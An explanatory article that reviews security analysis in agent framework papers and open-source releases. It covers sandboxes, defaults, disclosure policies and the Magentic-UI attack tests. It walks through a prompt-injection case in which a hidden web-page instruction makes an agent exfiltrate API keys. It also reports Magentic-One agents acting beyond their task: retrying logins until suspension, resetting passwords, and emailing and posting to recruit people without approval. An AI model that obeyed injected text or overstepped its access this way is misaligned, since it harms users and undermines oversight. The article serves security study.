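# How agent framework papers and releases handle security analysis

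## What is an agent framework, and what does a security analysis of one contain?

An agent framework is a software library or platform for building systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any function the framework can call on the model's behalf, such as a web search, a database query, a shell command, or a Python interpreter. Research groups publish frameworks alongside papers, companies and volunteers release them as open-source code, and other developers build products on them. The accompanying papers and release notes mostly cover which tasks an agent finishes and how often. A security analysis covers who might turn the same tools against the person running them, and what would stop that attacker.

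### The agent loop

Most frameworks run a version of the same loop. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a documentation page for its own framework, describes the loop in five steps. The framework calls the model with the prepared input, inspects the output, executes any tool calls and continues the loop, switches to another agent if the model has handed the task over, and returns a result once the model gives a final answer with no further tool calls. The model only produces text, so the framework finds any tool request in that text, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

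*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal description of the pattern. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the record of everything observed and done so far. The context matters for security because a web page fetched at step 3 becomes part of it and can influence step 4, and the notation doesn't mark who wrote the page. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the agent could only search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer, so a doctored article could have caused a wrong answer and not much else.

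Current frameworks let the model do more. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session where a developer asks for failing tests to be fixed. The model calls the shell to run the tests and gets back three failures. It reads two files, edits the code, runs the tests again, and on the fourth turn writes a one-line report. The developer typed one request, and the framework ran the shell commands the model produced.

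### Prompt injection, remote code execution and sandboxes

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data, such as a web page, but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it.

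The post's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can remove the cause of that attack by using parameterised queries, which keep commands and values separate so that the database never treats a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

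The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes attacks by what the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user and types into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker only needs to alter a document or web page that the model will later read. Indirect attacks are harder for frameworks to handle because the victim is a user who did nothing unusual.

It is less clear how much harm prompt injection has done so far. The security nonprofit OWASP ranked it first in the August 2026 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. However, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that it would not make the top ten if the list were ordered by incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That is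 plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had not yet put much effort into it.

Remote code execution is a flaw that lets an outsider run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. Ordinary software has had such flaws for decades, but agent frameworks add another route because many of them run model-written code as a feature. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore influence what code runs. David C rates the impact of a prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

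The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what executed code can reach, such as a container with no network access and none of the owner's files. Whether a user has a sandbox often depends on the framework's default, the setting it uses when the developer doesn't choose one. Defaults can be strict in one respect and loose in another. In the default permission mode of Anthropic's framework, a tool call that no rule allows goes to the developer's approval function, and the framework refuses the call if the developer hasn't supplied one. The same framework sets no default limit on the number of turns or on spending.

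### How a flaw becomes public

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to the maintainers and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* treats earlier publication as acceptable when maintainers do not respond or when they ask for too long a delay. Once a fix exists, the maintainers can publish a security advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability and lists the affected and fixed versions. The vulnerability may also receive a CVE, an identifier from the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities.

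Readers can calculate two intervals from such records. The time to first report runs from a framework's public release to the first public report of a vulnerability by an outsider. The exposure window runs from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of a fixed one. A long time to first report can mean either that the code is secure or that nobody looked for vulnerabilities.

Vulnerability records fit agents imperfectly. The CVE definition, which NIST's *Vulnerabilities* reproduces, describes a vulnerability as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware. But a framework can pass a hostile page to a model and run the resulting code without any of the framework's own code malfunctioning. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related gap in GitHub's advisories, which give the packages, versions, severity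 and a standard label for the coding weakness, but have no field for whether the attack went through a model. For example, the advisory for a template flaw in the spacy-llm library is correctly labeled as code injection, but the label omits the route through prompts and model output. Counts of prompt injection that rely on such labels will tend to be too low.

### Four kinds of text that readers confuse

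A paper on an agent framework can include a thoughtful and complete broader-impact statement and ethics statement without mentioning an attacker. A broader-impact statement covers the possible good and bad effects of the work on society. For a framework that summarises web pages and can also run Python, it might mention the hours that summaries save and the plagiarism they make easier. An ethics statement covers the ethical questions that the research raises or how the researchers did it, and might report that the annotators received a fair wage.

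A threat model states what is to be protected, from whom, what the attacker can do, and which defences are assumed to hold. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, includes one that concentrates on threats from untrusted external interactions. It treats the agent's kernel, the operating system, the hardware, the cryptography, and the model and its weights as trusted. It puts poisoned weights out of scope, so readers can tell that the analysis does not cover the risk of downloading weights from a stranger.

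A security test with results goes further, because someone carries out the attack and reports how often it worked. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), for example, reports a 100% success rate for attacks that exploit one agent's trust in another. Such a figure still needs a threat model, because the success rate for an attacker who can already send messages through one of the agents does not show how often an outsider who controls only a web page would succeed.

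### Six questions for any paper or release

The Threat Modeling Manifesto reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. It helps to ask more specific questions about agent frameworks.

1. *What is to be protected?* NIST sorts attackers' aims into disrupting a system, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information, and getting round restrictions on its use. A framework's authors should be able to name the files, credentials and outputs at stake.
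2. *Who is the attacker?* It could be the user, a stranger who can edit a web page, or the author of a plug-in. Each has different powers.
3. *Where can attacker text or data enter?* *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists web pages, code repositories, support tickets, emails and PDFs, and recommends treating the output of every tool as untrusted too.
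4. *Which component is trusted with what?* Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, builds a threat model around trust boundaries and the smallest set of components that everything else has to rely on. In a framework, the answer should make plain whether the model alone can decide to run code.
5. *What is the default defence?* A sandbox that the developer must find and switch on is an option, and the answer here concerns what happens without it.
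6. *Was it tested?* A test needs an attack, a configuration and a result. An artifact evaluation, in which a separate committee checks that a paper's code and data are available and work, does not by itself answer this question, since code can work perfectly and be easy to attack.

Even security specialists have written little about parts of the sixth question. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds concern ways of misleading the model through its input, such as prompt injection. Only three (3.5%) deal with the security of code execution.

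### A worked example

Suppose a developer installs the page-summarising framework on a laptop and keeps every default. The framework runs Python with the developer's permissions and without anyone's approval. The developer requests a summary of a product page. Someone with access to that page has hidden an instruction in it for the model to first run a short script that collects the API keys stored on the laptop and sends them elsewhere.

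The framework fetches the page and adds its text to the context. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, it outputs a call to the Python tool containing the script, and the framework runs it. The framework returns the output to the model, which then writes a good summary, so the developer may notice nothing wrong.

| Question | Answer for this framework |
|---|---|
| What is to be protected? | The developer's files and API keys, the laptop, and the accuracy of the summary |
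| Who is the attacker? | Anyone who can put text on a page that the agent will read, with no account on the laptop |
| Where can attacker text or data enter? | Through the fetched page, and again through whatever the Python code prints |
| Which component is trusted with what? | The model alone decides when Python runs; the interpreter has all of the developer's permissions |
| What is the default defence? | None, apart from the chance that the model ignores the hidden text |
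| Was it tested? | No. A test would plant instructions on many pages and count how often the code ran and what it reached |

Banning suspicious Python would not solve the problem, because the same call can be harmless or hostile. If the developer had asked for the average of the prices on the page, running some code would have been right. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) centre *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* on this dependence on context. They judge whether an action is legitimate or a violation by whose instruction led to it and whether it serves the authorised objective. The hidden script fails their test of source authorisation because the command came from the page, not the developer. It also fails data isolation because the keys left the place where they belonged.

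If the default were a sandbox with no keys, personal files or network access, the script would run but find nothing worth sending. David C relays a stricter rule that a model processing a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. Under that rule, the framework would withdraw the Python tool as soon as a stranger's page entered the context, which would also prevent the developer's price calculation.

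Neither measure protects the summary, which the page could still bias in the product's favour. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) notes more generally that isolation and permission rules constrain actions and information flows but cannot show that an authorised decision was correct. Still, losing the keys stored on a laptop is usually worse than reading a flattering summary. Steve Wilson, the founder of the OWASP list, follows roughly this reasoning in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), where he advises developers to assume that the AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

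### Who has to secure it

Maintainers often consider this the job of the developer who deploys the framework. LangChain, the company behind a widely used open-source framework of the same name, has vulnerability reporting rules that exclude prompt injection unless it is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's code. The rules also exclude flaws that appear only after a developer has relaxed a secure default. Under those rules, the attack on the laptop would probably not count as a vulnerability, because a Python tool that runs Python is working as designed.

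A reasonable case for this position is that maintainers cannot know what a developer will connect, and only the developer knows whether a database password also permits deletion. LangChain's *Security policy* therefore tells developers to restrict permissions, use sandboxes, and assume that a model may do anything its credentials allow.

Critics reply that most users keep the defaults, so advice that requires extra work will protect few of them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many users keep the defaults. The history of database injection gives the critics some support. David C says those attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods. But developers had a complete fix for database injection, whereas a better default for an agent can only limit the damage.

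The two sides disagree less than it seems. LangChain accepts reports about a project's default behaviour, and some of its repositories contain a threat model file that sets out trust boundaries and accepted risks. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a powerful tool that works as designed should come without a sandbox or an approval step. A large customer can press for changes privately, while a developer working alone gets whatever the release contains. Microsoft (2025), for example, described approaching LangChain about several security improvements it wanted before using the software in its own production systems.

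## What do the framework papers say about security?

The framework papers of 2022 to 2024 cover security briefly, mostly in ethics statements and appendices. Of the five compared below, only one reports anything close to a security test. In 2025, a Microsoft team published the results of 24 staged attacks on its own system.

### Six papers against the six questions

The comparison starts with *ReAct* (Yao and colleagues), which sets out the loop that later frameworks adopted. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a library whose agents solve a task by sending each other messages. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organises agents like the staff of a software company, with a product manager, an architect and engineers. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform whose agents write code, use a command line and browse the web. *Magentic-One* (Fourney,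 Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents that works through web and file tasks on its own. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adapts that team so that a person can plan with it, interrupt it and approve its actions. Both Magentic papers come from Microsoft Research, and both systems run on AutoGen.

In the table, "yes" means the paper answers the question as a matter of security. "Partly" means it covers one part of the system or raises the issue without specifics. ICLR is a large machine-learning conference. Microsoft issued *Magentic-One* as a technical report. "Preprint" describes the version compared, and the paper may have been published later.

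| Paper | Year | Venue | Place of the passage | What is protected? | Who attacks? | Where can text enter? | What is trusted? | Default defence? | Attack tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2022 | ICLR 2023 | Ethics statement | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| AutoGen | 2023 | Preprint | Ethics statement, appendix B | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| MetaGPT | 2023 | ICLR 2024 | Appendix D | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
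| OpenHands | 2024 | Preprint | Section 2.2, appendix B | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Magentic-One | 2024 | Technical report | Section 6.3 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Magentic-UI | 2025 | Preprint | Sections 6.3, 6.4 and 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first four papers do not name an attacker. They discuss mistakes a model might make, or the effects automation might have on jobs and privacy. None of the passages in the table lists the components that an attacker is assumed to be unable to subvert, so none is a full threat model, although the Magentic-UI paper includes most of the elements of one.

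The sample is illustrative and leaves out well-known papers, including those on CAMEL, ChatDev, SWE-agent, AIOS and AgentScope. Half of the sampled papers come from Microsoft, and Gagan Bansal is an author of all three. The improvement down the table may therefore reflect one group learning from its own experience more than a change across the field.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of what framework papers say about security. The closest work is two surveys of finished products. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented deployed agents and found that developers give ample information on capabilities and uses but limited information on safety and risk management. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) repeats the survey for 30 widely used agents. The finding supports the pattern in the table but doesn't prove it, because product documentation and research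 papers have different readers.

Reviews of agent security do not fill the gap either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers. It included only papers that specifically addressed agent security and presented an attack, a defence or an evaluation framework, so an agent framework paper with half a page on ethics would not qualify.

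### ReAct kept the dangerous actions out

Yao and colleagues placed one paragraph on ethics after their conclusion. They warn that a language model connected to the outside world may look up private or inappropriate information or take harmful actions. They avoided both dangers in their experiments by choosing suitable environments. The agent could read Wikipedia but not edit it. In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, it could go through the steps of a purchase without buying anything. They advise researchers to consider such risks before designing more extensive experiments.

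This was a good precaution for the experiments, because the agent could not spend money even if the model made an error or followed a sentence hidden in a product description. But the protection came from the two test environments, so a developer who copied the method did not get it. A year later, every agent in MetaGPT followed the ReAct pattern, and one of them ran code. Wu and colleagues also called the ReAct agent a notable example of LangChain's agents.

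The warning is also incomplete because it describes a model that misbehaves without a third party trying to make it do so. A developer who took the warning seriously might test the agent on many ordinary pages, see no harm, and never try a page written to mislead the agent.

### AutoGen and MetaGPT added code execution

The AutoGen paper's ethics statement has five headings: privacy, bias, accountability, users' trust and reliance, and unintended consequences. Only the last covers code execution. Under it, Wu and colleagues write that agents that change external environments by running code or calling functions, for example by installing packages, "could be risky". They leave it to developers to consider the risks and put safeguards in place.

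AutoGen usually pairs an assistant agent, which writes code, with a user proxy agent, which stands in for the human. The proxy normally passes on whatever the human types, but if the human types nothing, it executes any code in the assistant's message. An appendix to the paper recommends starting with a setting that always asks for human input, and considering a switch to one that never asks "once confident with small-scale success".

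That advice is sensible for debugging but inadequate for security, because success on a developer's own examples does not show how the agent reacts to text from an attacker. The same appendix lists "exploitation" among the things against which fail-safes will become important, but does not describe who might exploit what.

Of the earlier papers, the AutoGen paper also comes closest to a security test. Wu and colleagues rebuilt OptiGuide, a program that answers supply-chain questions by writing and running code, as a team of three agents. A Writer produces the code, a Safeguard checks it, and a Commander runs it only if the Safeguard judges it safe. They compared this team with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate Safeguard raised the F1 score for identifying unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

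F1 combines the share of flagged code that was really unsafe with the share of unsafe code that the system flagged. A developer deciding whether to run the output on a company server would want to see the second rate separately, because any unsafe code the system misses will run. The paper's main text also describes the tasks only as safe or unsafe, and does not mention attempts to get bad code past the Safeguard, such as adding a comment that the code has already passed review. The experiment is useful evidence that a second agent catches more unsafe code, but not that this agent would withstand deliberate attempts to evade it.

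MetaGPT's appendix D covers unemployment, transparency and privacy. Hong and colleagues write that MetaGPT "operates locally", that this ensures the privacy and security of user data, and that the software collects none of that data. For users who connect it to an outside model, they point to that provider's privacy policy.

Running MetaGPT locally addresses the worry that its makers might collect users' data. But it increases the risk from generated code, which has the user's own permissions unless something isolates it, as in the first section's worked example. According to Section 3.3 of the paper, the engineer agent writes code, runs it with unit tests, reads the errors and tries again, up to three times.

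The way the agents communicate adds an attack route that the appendix does not discuss. The product manager agent can search the web. It writes a requirements document into a message pool that all the agents share, the architect turns the requirements into a design, and the engineer turns the design into code and runs it. An instruction planted on a web page could in principle pass along that chain until the engineer executes it, even though the engineer never opened the page. The instruction might also get lost in the rewriting, and Hong and colleagues did not test which is more likely. They correctly present the shared pool as a gain in efficiency.

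Appendix D also gives two accounts of human control. The ethics passage describes humans as able to start, observe and stop the system "with the highest level of control". The limitations passage just before it lists interrupting each agent's running process as a key challenge for users. Both can be true, since killing the whole program is easier than halting one agent mid-task. But a user who notices a suspicious command needs to know whether they can stop a single agent or only the whole program, and how quickly.

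The two papers also show why researchers wanted agents to run code. Wu and colleagues found that CAMEL, an earlier framework in which agents cooperate by playing roles, could not solve most of the problems they gave it, mainly because it could not use tools or run code. Hong and colleagues found that letting the engineer run its code raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points on MBPP, a set of 427 short Python tasks. Code execution improved the results, but it was also the feature that most needed a security analysis, and the benchmarks did not measure its drawbacks.

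### OpenHands had a sandbox and little analysis of it

By 2024, isolation had become a selling point. OpenHands, which began as OpenDevin, starts a fresh Docker container for each session. The container shares the host computer's operating-system kernel but has its own files and processes. A small server inside the container runs each action and returns the result. When Wang and colleagues compared their platform with eleven others, they credited only four with built-in sandboxed code execution: AutoGen, OpenAgents, AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent. The seven without it included MetaGPT, LangChain and AutoGPT. This is one team's assessment of its rivals, and it records only whether a framework has the feature, which may not be on by default.

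OpenHands therefore had a much stronger default than the laptop in that example. Wang and colleagues call its container "securely isolated" but do not explain what it protects and what it does not. The container holds a command line, a Python server and a web browser, and the platform also gives it access to a folder of files that the user wants the agent to work on. On that description, instructions on a hostile web page could lead the agent to read the folder and send its contents out through the browser without anything escaping from the container. The rest of the computer would be safer, but the folder may hold the source code that a software company most wants to keep private.

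The OpenHands paper acknowledges in its ethics statement (appendix B) that agents may pose security risks as people deploy them more widely. It lists three ways the platform helps: it allows systematic evaluation that can find risks early, encourages interaction with humans over unsupervised operation, and gives safety researchers access to good agents. The list does not include the platform's sandbox.

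The first of those three would be a contribution if the evaluation included security. The paper integrates 15 benchmarks, which cover software repair, database queries, web tasks, reasoning and general assistance, and none of them has an attacker. The platform made it easier for others to add security tests, but its own results don't show how it behaves under attack.

Appendix A adds nothing about security, although the paper's conclusion refers to it for the challenges of developing "safe and reliable agents". The appendix lists plans for handling images and video, stronger agents, better file editing, better browsing and automatic design of workflows, which might make the agents more reliable.

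### What happened during the development of Magentic-One

Section 6.3 of the Magentic-One paper (Fourney et al.) is the most informative passage on risk from the period because it reports what the agents actually tried to do. The system has an Orchestrator that plans the work and four specialist agents, one each for browsing the web, reading files, writing code and running it in a terminal. It completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, which require research, file handling and calculation, and 32.8% of those in WebArena, which take place on imitation websites.

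As precautions, the team ran all tasks in containers, used synthetic websites where it could, chose models with strong safety training and content filters, and watched the logs during and after each run. The agents still behaved unexpectedly. When a configuration mistake stopped them from logging in to one WebArena site, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password.

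In other runs, the agents noticed that Postmill, WebArena's imitation of Reddit, was not the real site and tried to do the task on Reddit instead, but a network restriction blocked them. They accepted cookie agreements and terms of service without asking anyone, though they correctly refused to solve CAPTCHAs.

In a few cases, the agents tried to recruit people to help. They tried to post on social media and to email textbook authors, and once they drafted a freedom of information request to a government body.

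No attacker was involved in these incidents, but they matter for security because the model's own judgement did not stop the agents. According to Fourney and colleagues, the recruitment attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because a human observer stepped in. An agent following a stranger's hidden instruction would have faced the same obstacles, and giving it an email account would have removed one of them. Fourney and colleagues therefore call for as much oversight as possible and for "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

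The section then covers attacks that had not yet been observed. Agents on the public web might fall for the phishing and misinformation that deceive people, and the section notes with concern that the browsing agent only occasionally recognised that Postmill was not Reddit. An agent that holds personal details could reveal them. Attackers who expect agents to visit could plant prompt injections in web content. Someone could also start with harmless requests and escalate until the model agrees to something it would have refused at the start. The section suggests that exchanges between several agents could cause the same gradual escalation by accident.

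Their proposed remedies include tools for checking web addresses and security certificates, phishing examples in the training data, and human approval before any action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

The paper reports no tests of these attacks. Its evaluation consists of three benchmarks, experiments that remove one component at a time, and an error analysis. The most common error was that agents repeated an approach that was not working. Fourney and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations section that the benchmarks consider only whether final answers are correct. They describe red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, as "imperative".

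In an article that accompanied the release and shared the paper's title, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues report red-teaming for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and prompt injection, "finding no increased risk from our design". The article does not give the number of attacks tried, the model used, or the baseline for the risk comparison.

The last omission matters because, if the team compared the system with the bare model, it could be as easy to inject as the model and still show no increase. An injection would do far more harm in Magentic-One, which, unlike a chatbot, has a terminal. The same article recommends keeping a human in the loop and running all code in containers, which suggests that the team did not take the result to mean the system was safe.

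The choice of model matters too. Magentic-One used GPT-4o by default and let developers substitute another model. In later work on Magentic Marketplace, an environment for simulating trade between agents, Microsoft Research found GPT-4o significantly vulnerable to prompt injection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, nearly immune to the same attacks. These results do not transfer directly to Magentic-One, which is a different system, but they do make it hard to interpret a claim about a design's risk without knowing which model was used.

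### Magentic-UI and the first real attack test

Magentic-UI implements much of what section 6.3 recommended. The browser and the code each run in a container. The agent's browser is separate from the user's, so it does not share the user's saved logins. Users can give the agent a list of permitted websites, and it must ask before visiting any other.

An action guard checks each action before it happens. The developer labels every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because a click can open a menu or place an order, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user.

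Mozannar and colleagues then attacked the system with 24 scenarios of their own. Some were direct requests for risky actions, such as reading the private keys that give access to other computers. Others used tricks that work on people, including a fake browser update and a website that demands excessive permissions. A third group used prompt injection, for instance on a page written for a language model to summarise, with dangerous instructions for doing so. None of the attacks succeeded in the default configuration, but prompt injections succeeded when the protections were switched off.

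This is much better evidence than a promise to take care. The paper identifies the attacks and the configuration, and the comparison indicates that the protections made the difference, since the agents without them were open to injection. That is enough for a "yes" to the sixth question.

Twenty-four scenarios is still a small sample. Suppose they were independent random draws from all the attacks the system might meet, and each attack had the same probability $p$ of succeeding. The probability that none succeeded would be $(1-p)^{24}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.12. Seeing no successes is therefore compatible with attacks that work roughly one time in nine. The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios were not random draws. The people who built the defences also wrote the attacks, whereas a determined outsider would study the defences and keep adjusting.

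The three kinds of scenario in the Magentic-UI paper also omit attacks through outside tools. Users can connect Magentic-UI to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. A malicious tool provider could return hostile text as easily as a web page can.

It is also unclear how far the attack result applies to the setup used for the system's main benchmark scores. For the automated benchmarks, Mozannar and colleagues removed the user and let the system act autonomously, with settings that could approve every action automatically. In that mode it completed 82.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. The attack result comes from the default configuration, where a person can refuse an action, so developers cannot assume that one configuration would achieve both results.

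The defence depends heavily on the user, and the paper includes a study of how 12 participants behaved. Four endorsed an approval step for payments, while six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the answer anyway. The same participant felt confident leaving several tasks to run unattended because so many safeguards seemed to be in place. The sessions were short and the tasks harmless, so the study cannot show how often a tired user would approve a malicious request, but it suggests that the approval step will work less well than a count of blocked attacks implies.

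### The OpenHands toolkit for production

The OpenHands project changed its approach to security in a second paper, *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building agents for production use. Two of the toolkit's nine components deal directly with security: a registry for secrets such as passwords, and a component for security checks and confirmation. The sandbox, which the 2024 platform started for every session, is now optional. The sandboxing code is in a separate package to keep the core light, and the toolkit's server runs with or without containers.

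*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how the toolkit's security checks work. The agent rates the risk of each action it proposes as low, medium, high or unknown. An external service can provide a second rating. Two more checkers apply fixed rules to cases such as downloading code and immediately running it, writing directly to a disk, or deleting files on a catastrophic scale. When checkers disagree, the toolkit uses the most severe rating, and it treats a checker failure as a "high" rating. The developer chooses whether the toolkit asks the user about every action, only risky ones, or none. The toolkit also marks text from a code repository as untrusted before the model reads it.

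The fixed rules matter because a model that has accepted a hostile instruction may well treat the resulting action as part of its task and rate it as low risk. A rule that checks only the command is not affected by the instruction, although it will miss any attack that its author did not foresee. Taking the most severe rating forces an attacker to get past every checker.

The design shows that by 2025 the developers expected the toolkit to encounter hostile text in normal use. They also let users weaken the protection. Someone who runs the toolkit without a container and chooses a policy that never requires human approval loses both the isolation and the human check. Only testing can show how often attacks succeed under the stricter settings.

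### Were these only research prototypes?

The best defence of the earlier papers is that they describe research prototypes and don't aim to contribute to security. Yao and colleagues wanted to show that reasoning and acting help each other. Wu and colleagues wanted to show that conversations between agents are a convenient way to build applications, and they describe their work as in "its early experimental stages". Wang and colleagues call most agents of their time "research artifacts". Readers don't expect a paper on a prototype to test the security of a finished product, and a rushed security section by authors with no background in security might falsely reassure them.

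For ReAct the defence succeeds. The experiments could do no damage, and the authors warned others before they went further.

The case for leaving out a security analysis is weaker for frameworks, because their papers invite people to build on the software. The AutoGen paper (Wu et al.) presents a generic framework for applications "of various complexities" and includes some examples chosen for their real-world relevance. The MetaGPT paper (Hong et al.) calls its framework a useful platform for developing multi-agent systems. The OpenHands paper (Wang et al.) goes furthest. It stresses that the software's licence allows commercial use, expresses hope that the software will support "real-world applications across academia and industry", and reports 32,000 GitHub stars and more than 188 contributors. Anyone can award a star without installing the software, so stars measure interest rather than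 use, but they show that the audience extended well beyond a few laboratories.

Microsoft offered Magentic-One to "researchers and developers" and described it as a step towards agents for people's work and personal lives. It also disclosed the incidents and published the advice on containers, so a developer who read the material had fair warning.

MetaGPT discusses the system's effect on employment in an appendix, so lack of space does not explain much of the missing security analysis either. A paragraph no longer than that discussion could have stated that the engineer agent runs code with the user's permissions, that web text can influence the code, and that users should therefore run it in a container. Writing it would have required no experiment and no security expertise beyond what was needed to build the system.

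Magentic-UI is the most awkward case for the defence that research prototypes don't need a security analysis, because it also describes its system as a research prototype and yet reports tests of 24 attacks. Defenders could fairly reply that those attacks support the paper's main point about human oversight, whereas an attack on AutoGen would have shown nothing about conversations between agents. That justifies leaving out an extensive test, but not a description of the attacker, which takes only a few sentences and which any developer who deploys the framework will need.

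Researchers who publish frameworks also argue that developers who install one seldom read the paper and instead read the installation instructions, the warnings beside the code examples and the security policy, all of which can change with every version, unlike the paper. On this view, leaving a threat model out of the appendix does little harm if the release includes the security information developers need.

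## What do open-source releases say about security?

LangChain, Auto-GPT, CrewAI and OpenClaw came out as open-source code without a peer-reviewed paper, so any security analysis their makers had done had to reach users through the release itself. The maintainers of LangChain and OpenClaw now publish more about security than the first framework papers included, but much of it explains which attacks they do not consider flaws in their software.

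### Where security information appears in a release

Auto-GPT was an early experiment that let GPT-4 pursue a goal through a chain of its own actions. In the README (the repository's introductory page) for version 0.2.2, from about April 2023, its developers warn that plug-ins can run any Python code and could steal the user's API keys. They call continuous mode, in which the program acts without asking for approval, "potentially dangerous". They also recommend a virtual machine for tasks that need high security, but that recommendation comes at the end of the instructions for people without access to GPT-4, which other users had little reason to read.

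A security policy file, usually named SECURITY.md, gives outsiders an address for reporting flaws and lists what the maintainers will and won't treat as a vulnerability.

Documentation for an open-source release can include a full threat model and advice on tightening an installation. The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, includes both. In November 2026, its overview page, *Security*, linked to 17 further pages on the subject and pointed users to a command that checks whether an installation has drifted from the defaults.

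AG2's *Code execution in docker* (23 January 2024) announces a change to AutoGen, whose code the AG2 project continues. By default, AutoGen would try to run model-written code in a Docker container and would stop with an error if Docker was not running. Users could still choose to run the code directly on their own machines.

The defaults matter most, because they also affect people who don't read the documentation or warnings. Auto-GPT's warning about continuous mode helped only users who saw it, while its default of asking before each action protected everyone who kept that setting, unless they approved a batch of actions in advance. AutoGen's error message likewise interrupts users who would otherwise have run code unprotected and makes them choose whether to do so.

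### Three releases compared

The table compares LangChain's and OpenClaw's documents as of late 2026 with the early Auto-GPT release. It does not cover CrewAI. OpenClaw's gateway is the program that receives messages and passes them to the agent.

| | LangChain | OpenClaw | Auto-GPT 0.2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the documents | November–December 2026 | September–November 2026 | About April 2023 |
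| Threat model | In some repositories | Yes, labelled a draft | None in the README |
| Out of scope | Prompt injection alone; insecure settings that the developer chose; deprecated code; examples and templates | Prompt injection alone; exposure to the public internet; people who distrust each other sharing a gateway | No list, but a disclaimer of all liability |
| Reporting a flaw | Through Intigriti, a platform for vulnerability reports | By private email | No private channel in the README |
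| Sandbox by default | No; developers add their own | No; commands run on the host machine without approval | No; the user approves each action |

The two current projects handle security reports in similar ways. LangChain aims to validate critical reports within two working days and minor ones within 15. OpenClaw's maintainers ask researchers not to publish a vulnerability before it is fixed, and offer them credit.

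Auto-GPT's README instead had users accept every risk, including data loss, and agree to indemnify the developers. By December 2024, AutoGPT's documentation described an agent that could access only the files in its workspace folder unless the user lifted the restriction. AutoGPT (2025) acknowledged that its policies had not been adequate for the most serious reports from researchers, and revised them after a GitHub security programme in March 2025. The original program is still available as AutoGPT Classic, but the project no longer supports it and will not update the outside packages it depends on. Anyone who installs it today therefore also gets any flaws researchers have since found in those packages.

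The "no" for LangChain in the last row is less alarming than the "no" for OpenClaw because LangChain is a library, and an application built on it may have no tool that runs code. OpenClaw is a finished assistant with a command line, and its sandbox is off until the owner switches it on, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* as it stood in September 2026. Once on, the sandbox is strict. It is a Docker container with a read-only file system, no network connection and no access to the agent's usual workspace. AutoGen, using Docker, and the 2024 OpenHands platform both provided isolation by default.

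OpenClaw's maintainers describe the defaults as "conservative", which is fair with regard to access to the assistant. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. On most chat channels, a stranger who writes to the assistant gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and a group chat has to be on an approved list.

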